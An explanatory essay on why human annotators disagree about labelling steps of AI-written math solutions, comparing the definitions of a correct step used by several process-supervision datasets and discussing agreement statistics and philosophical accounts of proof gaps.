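# Disagreement over what counts as an error in a reasoning step

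## What is a step label, and how can two careful people give different ones?

A step label is a judgement, such as correct, neutral or incorrect, about one step of a written solution. A step is a numbered or separated unit of the solution, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. Language models, the AI systems that generate text, often write out their mathematics in steps, and research groups pay people to judge each one. These labellers range from trained annotators to mathematicians with doctorates. Developers use the labels to train process reward models, which score every step of a solution and not only its final answer. Researchers also use the labels as an answer key to test how well these models and other checkers find mistakes.

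OpenAI built the collection of step labels that later ones followed. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had labellers mark about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions, then trained a model to predict the mark at the end of each step. They scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities the model gave to its steps, which estimates the chance that every step is correct. Picking the highest-scoring of many attempts gave the right answer on 78.2% of the test problems, better than picking with a model trained only on final answers.

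Checking a final answer takes almost no effort, so the main reason to label steps is that a solution can reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. This is common on hard problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read solutions by a dozen open models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to one set of Olympiad-level problems. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found a reasoning error in 24 of 154 right-answer physics solutions from three frontier models. Labelling steps is also useful for proofs, which have no final answer to check because the question already states the conclusion.

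Expert reading is slow, so developers look for alternatives. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, report over 500 hours of human work for 1,860 steps of competition mathematics, or roughly sixteen minutes a step. One automatic method has a model continue the solution many times from a given step and scores the step by the share of continuations that reach the known answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that automatic labels can still be worse than human ones. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a checker trained without step labels, on 3,200 solutions marked only as right or wrong overall. Its main result, though, is a score of 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, where human experts wrote the answer key, so some of the missing 15 points could come from the key rather than the checker.

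That key consists of first-error labels, which give the number of the earliest step that the labeller judges to contain an error, or a mark that there is none. ProcessBench counts steps from 0 and writes −1 for a clean solution. Labellers stop at the first error because later steps become hard to judge. If a solution wrongly finds x = 2 where x is 3, the next line may follow every rule of algebra and still use the wrong number. Experts disagree even about where the first error is. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three people with doctoral-level mathematics, added up to two more when the first three differed, and still had to discard about 30% of the solutions because no three labels matched.

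### A proof in four steps

A small example shows where such differences come from. Here is a proof that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n.

1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1).
2. Of three consecutive integers, one is divisible by 3 and at least one is divisible by 2.
3. Hence 6 divides the product (n − 1)n(n + 1).
4. So 6 divides k³ − k, as required.

The theorem is true, and anyone can confirm step 1 by multiplying out. Suppose two labellers, A and B, who both know the subject, read the proof carefully.

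Step 2 is true, but the solution gives no reason for it. The short reason is that three consecutive integers leave the remainders 0, 1 and 2 on division by 3, in some order, and even numbers alternate with odd ones. A passes the step because any likely reader knows this. B marks it incorrect, arguing that the problem is an exercise in elementary divisibility and this fact is most of what the solution is supposed to show. They disagree about a gap, a place where the written argument does not say why a claim follows.

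The gap in step 3 is more serious. Two numbers can each divide a third without their product dividing it. For example, 4 and 6 both divide 12, but 24 does not. The inference works for 2 and 3 because they are coprime (they share no factor greater than 1), but the proof omits this. Multiplying the even number by the multiple of 3 doesn't fill the gap, because they may be the same number, as in 5, 6, 7. A thinks the conclusion is true and that anyone could supply the missing remark. B thinks the step could rest on either the correct rule about coprime numbers or the false rule that fails for 4 and 6, and does not want to give credit for reasoning that may not be there.

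The letter k first appears in step 4, without explanation. A reads it as a typo for n or as a harmless change of letter in a statement about all integers. B reads it as a new, undefined quantity, and so concludes that the last line is not the statement to be proved.

Another proof is the single line "n³ − n = 6·C(n+1, 3), and a binomial coefficient is an integer." Here C(n+1, 3) is the number of ways to choose 3 things from n + 1, which equals (n + 1)n(n − 1)/6. A finds the proof complete and rather elegant. B points out that the theorem covers every integer, but one cannot choose from a negative number of things. The gap is easy to fix, because replacing n with −n only changes the sign of n³ − n, but the proof omits this step. B might add that "C(n+1, 3) is an integer" is the theorem in other notation. A would answer that counting gives an independent reason to believe it.

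Disputes like these affect the scores. Suppose a process reward model gives the four steps of the longer proof probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.97. The proof's score is their product, 0.86. If the model had learned from labellers who split evenly over gaps like the one in step 3, it might give that step 0.5 instead, and the score would fall to 0.45.

### Mistakes, standards and readings

When A and B give one step different labels, the simplest explanation is a labelling mistake, meaning a label that is wrong by the labeller's own standard. If B multiplies out step 1 carelessly, gets n³ + n and marks the factorisation incorrect, B will withdraw the label on seeing the algebra. A labeller can also pass a step by mistake. Someone who thinks every use of coprimality must be mentioned, but passes step 3 because they are tired, has mislabelled it, even though 6 does divide the product.

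When two labellers apply different standards, neither has to withdraw a label, because each label is right by the standard its labeller applied. They usually differ in their standard of rigor, the stated or tacit rule for how much justification a claim needs. Instructions can set this standard. Yeadon and colleagues do not count a plausible claim as false merely because its proof is missing, which favours A on steps 2 and 3. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), annotators accept a claim only when the proof sufficiently justifies it, which gives some support to B. An instruction that asks only for "incorrect" steps is underspecified, because it permits both labels for step 3. Each labeller will then apply their usual standard, probably without noticing that the instruction left the choice open.

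Sometimes A and B share a standard and still differ because the text can be read in two ways. Both may hold that an undefined symbol is an error and that a typing slip is not, but disagree about step 4 because the text doesn't show which of these the k is. Similarly, whether the one-line proof has a gap depends on which definition of C(n+1, 3) its writer had in mind. Some authors define it by counting, in which case the proof is missing the negative case. Others define it by the formula for any integer n, in which case the value is known to be always an integer, since C(−m, 3) is just −C(m+2, 3).

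A single disagreement can have more than one of these causes. In step 3, A and B disagree about how much a proof must state and about what the writer was probably thinking.

Researchers who study the labelling of ordinary language make similar distinctions. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) call it annotation error when a label rests on invalid reasons, and human label variation when people assign different labels for valid reasons. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) examined a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another. They traced disagreement to uncertain meaning, underspecified guidelines and the annotators' own behaviour. One of their texts mentions squeezing about forty thousand people into some place, possibly a stadium. Three annotators said it follows that the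 place doesn't hold many people, and two said the text contradicts this.

Labellers can disagree even about steps in mathematics, where terms like "divides" have exact definitions, because a step label often covers more than truth. It may also cover whether the step is sufficiently justified, and "sufficiently" is about as vague as "many".

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) list five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. They argue that problems that look alike in the finished labels often need different changes to the annotation process. For example, a second look will correct B's algebra in step 1 but won't change B's label for step 3, because B has already examined that step.

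### Percent agreement and kappa

Labelling teams usually sum up disagreement in a number. The plainest is percent agreement, the share of items to which two labellers give the same label. Suppose A and B label 100 steps, with this result:

| | B marks wrong | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| A passes | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

They agree on 6 + 84 = 90 of the 100 steps, so percent agreement is 90%. But somebody who passed every step without reading it would also agree with A on 90.

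Cohen's kappa, named after Jacob Cohen, who proposed it in 1960, corrects for agreement of this cheap sort. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the definition as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, if each labeller kept to their own overall rate of marking errors but scattered the marks at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0; a negative value means that the labellers agree less often than chance would have them do.

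In the example, A marks 10% of steps wrong and B marks 12%. By chance, they would both mark the same step wrong with probability 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012, and both pass it with probability 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.792. Adding these gives Pₑ = 0.804, so κ = (0.900 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.096 / 0.196, or about 0.49.

Kappa comes out low because errors are rare. When both labellers pass nearly every step, chance alone produces 80% agreement. That leaves only about 20 points for improvement over chance, and ten disagreements per 100 steps use up half of them. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares tables of 100 cases that all have 90% agreement. Kappa is 0.44 when two raters both say yes to 85 cases and no to 5, with the disagreements split evenly between the two directions. It is 0.74 when they both say yes to 70 and no to 20, with all ten disagreements in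 one direction. It falls to −0.05 when they both say yes to 90 and never both say no.

Real labelling projects differ in how common faulty work is. For *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), two qualified mathematicians accepted or rejected 180 model-written solutions, most of them proofs. They agreed on 89.4%, almost exactly the same rate as A and B, but their kappa was 0.771 rather than 0.49. Faulty work was common in that project, where human judges accepted an estimated 48% of the larger sample from which the 180 came. The difference in kappa therefore doesn't show that A and B were less careful.

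Reporting agreement on errors and on passes separately is a partial remedy, which Shankar and Bangdiwala credit to Cicchetti and Feinstein. For A and B, agreement on errors is 2 × 6 / (10 + 12), or 0.55, and agreement on passes is 2 × 84 / (90 + 88), or 0.94. The separate figures show that the trouble is in the steps that A or B marked wrong.

The table doesn't show why A and B disagree, and neither do percent agreement and kappa. The ten disputed steps might be ten lapses of attention. Or both labellers might be careful but strict about different things, so that the six steps only B marked are all gaps like the one in step 3, and the four only A marked are all stray letters like the k. The table would be the same in either case. Kappa also barely changes if B simply has the stricter standard. If A marks 6 steps wrong and B marks the same 6 and 10 more, agreement is still 90% and kappa is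 0.50. To learn the cause, somebody has to look at the steps themselves and at the labellers' reasons.

A and B may also have missed the same false claim in some of the 84 steps that both passed. Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators can agree because they share a flawed assumption or misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. If A and B had both learned to accept unstated coprimality, step 3 would count among their agreements.

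## What do labelling instructions mean by a correct step?

A and B could settle many of their disputes by consulting the instructions, if every project defined a correct step in the same way. In fact, projects use at least five definitions. Depending on the project, a step is correct if:

- it asserts nothing false;
- it follows from the question and from earlier correct steps;
- a reader can check it quickly and it is a sensible thing to try;
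- an expert finds no error in it; or
- a solver can still reach the right answer from it.

A labeller using any of these definitions would usually reject a mistake that makes the answer wrong. The definitions differ on steps that are true but unexplained, true but useless, or false but harmless.

### Truth, derivation and expert judgement

Yeadon and colleagues ask their physicists to find the earliest step that states something false about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. Wrong equations, numbers, physical laws and assumptions about the problem all count. An omitted derivation does not count by itself. If a solution skips a derivation and then states a wrong result, the error is the wrong result.

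The clause about earlier reasoning means the rule covers more than formulas. If a writer says "as shown in step 2" when step 2 didn't show it, the writer has made a false claim about the solution, and a labeller can mark that step as wrong even if its result is true.

Oddly, the rule makes it safer for writers to say less. Step 3 of the proof, "Hence 6 divides the product", passes because the claim is true. Had the writer added "because the product of two divisors of a number always divides it", the step would fail because that reason is false, though the writer's thinking might be the same in both versions. Taken alone, the rule would even pass a solution that asserts nothing. Yeadon and colleagues avoid the worst cases by labelling the final answer separately, so such a solution would still not be credited with a correct answer.

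Pandit and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which labellers pass a step only if its calculations contain no mistakes and its conclusions can be deduced from the question and earlier correct steps. Labellers therefore reject any step that rests on an incorrect one. The list of errors also includes an "unfounded logical leap". When a step uses a theorem, labellers check that the theorem's assumptions hold and that the solution states and applies its consequence correctly.

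If "deducible" had its widest meaning here, a proof that 6 divides n³ − n could consist of that statement alone, since the theorem is deducible from the rules of arithmetic. The instructions exclude this by banning leaps, but they don't specify how long a step must be before it counts as a leap.

The models that Pandit and colleagues tested also worked from a looser definition than the people did. The prompt for judging every step defines a correct step as one whose content is correct and logically consistent with the problem and the earlier steps. A step can be consistent with these without being deducible from them. For example, asserting the theorem at the start of its own proof is consistent with the question but proves nothing. A model that followed its prompt could therefore accept an unjustified step that the human answer key marks wrong, and lose points. This probably explains only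 a small part of the models' failures, since with the same prompt GPT-5 caught 79% of the incorrect steps and GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, caught 14%.

Zheng and colleagues leave the decision to the expert. They describe four kinds of error:

- mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation or formula;
- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption;
- conceptual errors, where the writer misunderstands or misapplies an idea;
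- completeness errors, where the solution lacks a crucial condition, a constraint or a necessary justification.

The instructions present the listed errors as typical cases and encourage annotators to use their own expertise to find others. A mathematician can then mark an error that isn't on the list. The drawback is that whether a step counts as correct depends on what three experts happen to agree on.

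The experts also do not record which kind of error they found, because Zheng and colleagues considered sorting errors by type intractable. The answer key gives only the error's location, so someone who disputes a label can't tell whether the experts found a false equation or a missing justification.

### Steps that help the reader

Lightman and colleagues released their labels as PRM800K. About 95% of them come from the project's second phase, in which OpenAI's instructions gave labellers four options: Great, Okay, Bad and Unsure. The first three correspond to positive, neutral and negative in the paper.

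A Great step must be correct, verifiable, appropriate to what came before, and insightful. It is verifiable if the labeller can confirm it in about 30 seconds, or somewhat longer if they are rusty in that area of mathematics. They may use a calculator for simple sums or look up a theorem with a quick search. They mark the step Bad if they feel the need for pencil and paper, because the writer has not explained it well enough, or if the theorem is too obscure for a quick search.

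A step is insightful if a smart person might reasonably try it. An approach that eventually fails can still be Great, as long as the failure is not immediately obvious, because OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from unsuccessful attempts. A false statement is always Bad, but labellers also reject true steps that are off topic, go in circles or head into an obvious dead end.

The 30-second test makes a step's label depend on how quickly the labeller can check it. Suppose a solution contains the correct step n⁵ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1)(n² + 1). One labeller sees the two differences of squares and confirms it in five seconds. Another, following the same instructions, needs more than 30 seconds to check it on paper and marks it Bad.

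Labellers use Okay for steps that are reasonable and correct but contribute nothing essential, such as a restatement of the problem or a remark that it looks hard. OpenAI's example is finding the last digit of 2^10000. A solver who writes out 2¹, 2², 2³, … is making progress at first, because the last digits 2, 4, 8, 6 will start to repeat. After a while, writing out more powers only delays noticing the repetition, and the labels should change from Great to Okay. The instructions allow that change anywhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰, so two labellers can give 2⁸ different labels and both be right.

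Lightman and colleagues describe the neutral label in two ways. In the main text, it is for ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the appendix, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and a positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress. A subtly misleading step seems unlikely to meet these conditions. The appendix would then make it negative, as it does any step that is neither neutral nor positive.

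Labellers also applied the distinction between neutral and positive loosely. In one solution about the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, a labeller gave a neutral label both to a restatement of the question and to the next step, which proposed factoring both numbers into primes. That proposal sets the direction for the whole solution, which the instructions mention as something that lifts a step above Okay.

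Lightman and colleagues allowed neutral labels so that they could decide later how to treat them. They got their result of 78.2% by counting neutral as positive, while counting it as negative gave 77.4%. When they scored a solution by its lowest step probability instead of the product, the figures were 77.6% and 77.8%, respectively. How they treated neutral labels made little difference to picking right answers. The test graded only the answers, so it didn't measure whether the neutral steps were sound.

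OpenAI reserved the Unsure label for steps that its instructions had not anticipated. It asked labellers to use the label sparingly and planned to revise the instructions after reviewing those steps. Labellers torn between Great and Okay, or between Okay and Bad, were told to pick one and not worry about being perfectly systematic. Unsure therefore marks steps that fit no other label, but not steps that could fit two because the instructions are underspecified.

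### Steps from which the answer is still in reach

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaces the labeller with sampled continuations, and defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct final answer. If N continuations from the step end in the answers a₁, …, a_N, and the known correct answer is a*, the label can take two forms:

hard label = 1 if aⱼ = a* for at least one j, and 0 otherwise

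soft label = (number of j for which aⱼ = a*) / N

The method needs an answer to compare with, so it can't label the proof about n³ − n as it stands. Suppose the problem is instead to find the largest integer that divides n³ − n for every integer n, which is 6. If seven of eight continuations from step 3 end in 6, step 3 gets a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.875.

Now suppose the solution had begun with the false equation n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 2). Most continuations will go wrong, but one of the eight might reveal the error by testing a few small values of n and reach the answer 6. The soft label is then 0.125, but the hard label is still 1, which marks the false equation as a correct step.

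Drawing more continuations makes this worse. If each one has a 10% chance of recovering from the error, the chance that at least one of N recovers is 1 − 0.9^N, or 34% for 4 continuations and 81% for 16. *Math-Shepherd* compares its labels with human ones for 160 steps and reports 86% accuracy, but also a problem with false positives as the number of continuations grows.

The soft label does not drift upward in this way, but it depends on the model that writes the continuations as well as on the step itself. A weak model may seldom finish a solution after a true and clever step, while a strong model may often recover from a false step.

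Pandit and colleagues object that process reward models measure only whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct. This fairly describes models trained on labels like *Math-Shepherd*'s, but is too sweeping for those trained on PRM800K, where people judged the steps themselves.

People can also label by a version of this definition. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*, had annotators mark solutions to grade-school problems. Their manual describes positive and neutral steps as those from which the correct final output "remains attainable", and negative steps as those that leave the path to the correct solution. Its examples of errors include 11 × 11 = 133 and multiplying a speed by a number of days when the calculation calls for hours. A later step can always correct an earlier one, so a literal reading of "attainable" would excuse nearly everything,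 including these errors. The annotators presumably ask instead where the solution would end up if its writer carried on without noticing the mistake.

### Redundant steps

Zeng and colleagues explicitly tell annotators not to mark an unnecessary or repetitive step as an error unless it directly causes an error or prevents the solution from reaching the result.

Other projects treat such steps differently. Suppose the writer of the n³ − n proof adds a true but useless remark after step 3, "Clearly, n³ − n is also even." Yeadon and colleagues would not count it as an error, because their rules allow irrelevant true statements. Labellers for Pandit and colleagues would also pass it, since it follows from step 3. Zheng and colleagues do not list redundancy among their four kinds of error, so their experts would probably pass it too. The remark would hardly affect *Math-Shepherd*'s continuations.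 A PRM800K labeller would mark it Okay. If the writer then repeated the remark in five different ways, the label would drop to Bad, because the solution would have fallen into a repetitious pattern.

Now suppose the added remark is "Incidentally, 5 never divides n³ − n." This is false, since n = 4 gives 60, but nothing later depends on it. Yeadon and colleagues count it as an error, because their rule includes irrelevant false statements. PRM800K labellers would mark it Bad. Labellers for Pandit and colleagues would mark it incorrect, but they could still mark the next step correct, since it does not depend on the remark. With *Math-Shepherd*'s method the remark would almost certainly pass, since a model can ignore it and still answer 6. In MR-GSM8K the label is uncertain, because the remark is a mathematical mistake but also an unnecessary step that does not harm the result.

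### The four-step proof under each definition

The table gives the label for each step of the original proof. "Open" means that the definition allows either "correct" or "incorrect". The last column assumes that the question asks for the largest divisor, so that there is an answer to check, and that the model usually finishes the solution successfully.

| Step | Yeadon and colleagues | Pandit and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | *Math-Shepherd* |
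|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1) | correct | correct | positive | correct | correct |
| 2. One of three consecutive integers is divisible by 3, at least one by 2 | correct | correct | positive | open | correct |
| 3. Hence 6 divides the product | correct | open | positive | open | correct |
| 4. So 6 divides k³ − k, as required | correct | open | positive, neutral or negative | open | correct |

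Step 1 gets the same verdict everywhere, because it is true, anyone can check it in a few seconds, and the proof needs it.

Step 2 is true, and a PRM800K labeller can quickly confirm it. Pandit and colleagues let a solution use a known result if its assumptions hold, and the result used here applies to any three consecutive integers. Only Zheng and colleagues' instructions could support B's complaint about the missing reason, because their experts may decide that the reason was a necessary justification.

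The labels diverge further at step 3. Yeadon and colleagues would count the step as correct because its claim is true. A PRM800K labeller can confirm within seconds that 2 and 3 share no factor, and the instructions don't require the writer to have said so. Labellers for Pandit and colleagues must check the assumptions of any result the step uses, but the writer hasn't named one. The step passes if it uses the rule about coprime divisors and fails if it uses the false one. For Zheng and colleagues, the missing remark about coprimality could be a "crucial condition", and the expert decides whether its absence matters.

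Step 4 contains the stray letter k. The sentence is true for every integer k, so Yeadon and colleagues would record no error. Under their rule, B could fail the step only by arguing that k is a new quantity, which would make "as required" a false claim about the problem. Pandit and colleagues tell labellers to document every error, however minor, but do not settle whether a changed letter is an error. Their labellers must also reject step 4 if they have rejected step 3. Zheng and colleagues describe four kinds of error without mentioning notation, so the expert again decides.

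PRM800K's instructions allow all three labels for step 4. A labeller who ignores the letter can mark the step positive. One who finds it slightly confusing can mark the step neutral, since the instructions allow that label for true steps that are a little confusing. A labeller who thinks the coprimality remark was essential could mark the step negative, because the last step of a proof is positive only if the whole solution is complete. That labeller would be marking step 4 down for an omission in step 3, which they had just marked positive.

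In ProcessBench's numbering, the table allows −1, 1, 2 or 3 as the first-error label for this proof. It rules out only 0, which would mean an error in the opening step.

### A theorem asserted without proof

Two of the definitions conflict outright over a solution that consists of one step: "6 divides n³ − n for every integer n."

The statement is true, and Yeadon and colleagues do not count a missing proof as an error in itself, so their labellers would pass it. Zheng and colleagues, however, count missing "necessary justifications that affect the solution's validity" as errors. The whole justification is missing here, so an expert applying their definition should mark step 0 as an error.

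The words "that affect the solution's validity" do not remove the conflict. It makes more sense to call a solution valid when its argument establishes the conclusion, not just when the conclusion is true, and this solution has no argument. If a true conclusion were enough, a missing justification could never affect validity, and the words would have no use. They do make the conflict smaller for minor gaps. Many experts would agree with Yeadon and colleagues about step 2 of the longer proof, because they would not consider a reason necessary there.

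Two labellers, one for each project, could read the one-line solution carefully and give it opposite labels. Part of the disagreement over steps therefore comes from the word "correct", which can mean that a claim is true, well supported, clear to a reader or useful for reaching an answer.

### Labels made for different uses

The definitions cannot be put in a single order of strictness. Labels from different datasets therefore do not measure one property, and researchers cannot convert one project's labels into another's by moving a threshold. The false remark about 5 fails under the rules of Yeadon and colleagues but passes with *Math-Shepherd*'s method. A true remark that leads the model into a calculation it always gets wrong fails with *Math-Shepherd*'s method but passes under Yeadon and colleagues' rules. A true equation that takes five minutes to check is also Bad in PRM800K but correct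 for Yeadon and colleagues, and the unproved theorem is an error for Zheng and colleagues but not for Yeadon and colleagues.

The difference is largest for solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Each step of such a solution can lead to the right answer, because the rest of the solution does. None of the steps is therefore wrong by *Math-Shepherd*'s definition, although sampling may find no successful continuation and produce a label of 0. Yet the experts working for Zheng and colleagues marked errors in many solutions that had the right answer.

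Zheng and colleagues tested several open process reward models, three of them trained by *Math-Shepherd*'s method or something close to it. The open models were worse at finding the first error in a solution than a model the team trained on PRM800K, and they did poorly on harder problems. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the open models generalise poorly, which may well be true. But a model that could perfectly predict whether the correct answer was still reachable would also miss many of the errors that the experts marked, so poor generalisation may not be the only reason for the low scores.

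Pandit and colleagues report that one process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify at the same task of finding the first error in a solution. Hard2Verify defines a correct step differently, but it also has harder problems, more open-ended questions and solutions by stronger models. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

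A defender of this variety would reply that each definition suits a different use. Someone monitoring a model's claims about physics mainly needs to know whether they are false, and can tolerate a skipped derivation. A competition grader has to check whether each claim is supported, because full marks depend on it. Developers who want readable solutions have good reason to penalise steps that a person can't check. A benchmark that covers everything from grade-school sums to Olympiad problems may need to leave room for expert judgement. If the aim is to pick the attempt most likely to end in the right answer, the chance of reaching that answer is close to what one wants to know.

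This reply is a good reason not to look for a single best definition. But it holds only while people use labels for their original purpose, and they often don't. Zheng and colleagues, for example, trained a model on PRM800K's labels and graded it by their own experts' judgement. Matching the definition to the use also doesn't fill in the cells marked "open". If A and B both worked for Zheng and colleagues, on the same task and with the same instructions, they could still disagree about step 3.

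## Is a true statement an error if its proof is left out?

A and B agree that steps 2 and 3 of the n³ − n proof are true. B's complaint is that the writer does not explain why. Whether that makes a step wrong depends largely on what is missing, and there are four cases to separate:

- A routine inference left to the reader, as in step 3, which never mentions that 2 and 3 are coprime.
- A true claim with no argument, such as step 2's claim about three consecutive integers.
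- A known theorem cited without proof. Another writer might put, "By Fermat's little theorem, 3 divides n³ − n." The theorem is that a prime p always divides nᵖ − n.
- An omission that hides the main difficulty. Suppose the next exercise is to prove that 30 divides n⁵ − n, and a solution reads: "n⁵ − n = (n³ − n)(n² + 1), so 6 divides it by the last exercise. Clearly 5 divides it too, so 30 does."

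Everything in the last solution is true, but it uses the word "clearly" in place of an argument for divisibility by 5, the only new thing to prove. The missing argument is short. If n leaves remainder 0, 1 or 4 on division by 5, then 5 divides n, n − 1 or n + 1, respectively. If the remainder is 2 or 3, then 5 divides n² + 1.

The cases differ by degree. A number theorist would call step 2 routine, but it may be the main difficulty for a pupil who has just met divisibility. Philosophers of mathematics have tried to describe which omissions are acceptable. Each of their accounts can be tried as a labelling rule, though they weren't written for labellers.

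### Translation into a formal proof

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. Mathematicians rarely write such proofs. Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, quotes the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, who wrote in 1986 that a proof in practice is a sketch with enough detail for "a routine translation" into a formal one. Bourbaki, a group of mainly French mathematicians who published under that name, similarly held that a writer can stop adding detail once the translation would be "no more than an exercise of patience". Hamami calls this the standard view and considers it almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians today.

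Under this rule, a labeller passes a step if expanding it into a formal proof would take only patience. Step 3 passes because the product is even, so it equals 2a for some integer a. Since 3 divides 2a, and 3 is a prime that does not divide 2, it must divide a. So a = 3b for some integer b, and the product is 6b. Step 2 also passes, since it can be proved by checking the possible remainders.

Hamami takes "routine" to mean that an algorithm could do the translation. But a program that is good at finding proofs could expand even the bare theorem into a formal proof. The theorem would then count as its own proof, as it would under the widest reading of "deducible" in Hard2Verify's instructions. Hamami avoids this problem by limiting the first stage of the translation to gaps that a typical reader could fill, so the permitted size of a gap depends on the reader rather than the formal system.

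Such a translation can also fail when the proof is correct. _Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE_ (2026) describes AI agents translating a proof from quantum complexity theory into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. When an agent or reviewer suspected a discrepancy with the original paper, the project's rules required a note that isolated the step and stated a testable claim or a counterexample. The project resolved all 25 notes. Two of them led to corrected conditions in the paper's main theorem. In three others, the fault was in the early formal version and the paper's statements did not change, so a labeller who treated every failed translation as an error in the proof would have been wrong about those three.

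People who translate a proof into a formal system must also decide which omissions are the writer's fault. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) formalises proofs from Euclid's *Elements* and marks 17 gaps in the reasoning of Book III. One is in a proposition about two lines that cross inside a circle. Euclid covers the cases where both lines or neither line passes through the centre, but not the case where only one does. The paper does not count the ordinary small steps that its formal system needed as gaps, and it describes what counts as a gap as subjective.

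A labeller can use formal translation to find out whether a claim holds and under what conditions, but not how much of the argument the writer had to include.

### What a typical reader can fill in

Hamami also describes how mathematicians judge rigor in practice, and this account does not depend on formal proofs. A reader who cannot see at once that an inference is valid tries to break it into smaller inferences that are obvious. The proof is rigorous if a typical member of the relevant mathematical community can do this for every inference in a reasonable amount of time, using methods that are part of the community's common background knowledge. A lemma that would take a typical reader a few days to prove is too large a gap.

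On this account, an inference is obvious when it fits a pattern the reader has learned. Hamami's example comes from the standard proof that √2 is irrational, which goes from "a² is even" to "a is even". A beginning student may have to prove this. Once the student has proved in general that n² is even only if n is, the inference becomes a single recognisable move. Similarly, someone who has often combined coprime divisors sees Step 3 as one move, while a beginner needs the argument with 2a and 3b.

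Hamami's definition makes a much better labelling rule than Mac Lane's, because it tells the labeller what to try and when to give up. But it is relative to a given mathematical practice and doesn't quantify "reasonable", so a labelling project has to specify both the practice and the number. OpenAI's instructions for PRM800K give a time, about 30 seconds, but they don't specify the practice, so that depends on who is labelling.

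Ashton (2024), in *A Social Epistemological Approach to Mathematical Rigor*, drops the link between rigor and formal proof, arguing that mathematicians are convinced by the steps themselves, not by the thought that a formal proof could exist. On this view, an inference is rigorous when the mathematician judges that it would convince an imagined "universal audience" made up of everyone. Rigor then comes in degrees, because a proof can have more or fewer steps that this audience would accept.

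Ashton's view explains the dispute over step 2 rather well, since A and B imagine different audiences. It does not help them settle the dispute, because each can honestly report that their imagined audience agrees with them. A labeller who may only write "correct" or "incorrect" also needs a cut-off, and treating rigor as a matter of degree does not provide one.

### What the writer had in mind

Fallis (2003), in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs*, classifies gaps by what the writer did. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) summarises the main kinds:

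- In an inferential gap, the conclusion does not follow by basic inferences in the way the writer had in mind.
- In an enthymematic gap, the writer has worked through the details and leaves some out because the intended audience won't need them.
- In an untraversed gap, the writer has not tried to verify every step. If no other mathematician has done so either, the gap is universally untraversed.

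Fallis does not treat all omissions as lapses. According to Hamami's account of Fallis's paper, mathematicians leave steps unstated ("enthymematic gaps") mainly because listing every step is a poor way to communicate a proof.

Step 3 could contain any of these gaps, depending on whether its writer left out the rule about coprime divisors because it seemed obvious, never checked the inference, or relied on the false rule. Fallis's distinctions describe B's worry about the step, but a labeller who sees only the finished solution can't tell which gap it has.

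A, by contrast, applies Hamami's test, which depends on what a reader could fill in, not on what the writer knew. The two can easily differ when the labeller is a mathematician and the writer is a language model.

Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers and found that their practices limit the number of certain intentional gaps that reach print. Andersen concluded that the universally untraversed gaps in published proofs may not be few but are "quite innocent". This supports A's tolerance for gaps in journal articles. But a model's solution has not been refereed before it reaches the labeller, whose role is the closest to a referee's.

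As another safeguard, a journal referee who gets stuck can ask the author for the missing argument. According to *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023), a gap may refute a proof if neither the reader nor the author can fill it. Labellers normally have to decide from the text alone, so they need a rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt.

### Rules for "similarly" and "clearly"

Writers often skip an argument by pointing to an earlier one. Pandit and colleagues call this "hand-wavy" but do not reject it outright. In their example, the writer proves Case 1 and then states that Case 2 follows by a similar argument. The labeller must check that the assumptions behind Case 1 also hold in Case 2 and that the same reasoning or calculation applies. If both are true, the step is correct.

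Suppose the solution about n⁵ − n had used "similarly" instead of "clearly": "Three consecutive integers include a multiple of 3, so 3 divides the product. Similarly, 5 divides it." The second claim is true, but the same argument does not prove it, because three consecutive integers such as 1, 2 and 3 may include no multiple of 5. A labeller following the rule should mark the step incorrect. The labeller should accept the step if a solution proves by remainders that one of any three consecutive integers is a multiple of 3, then adds that one of any five is similarly a multiple of 5.

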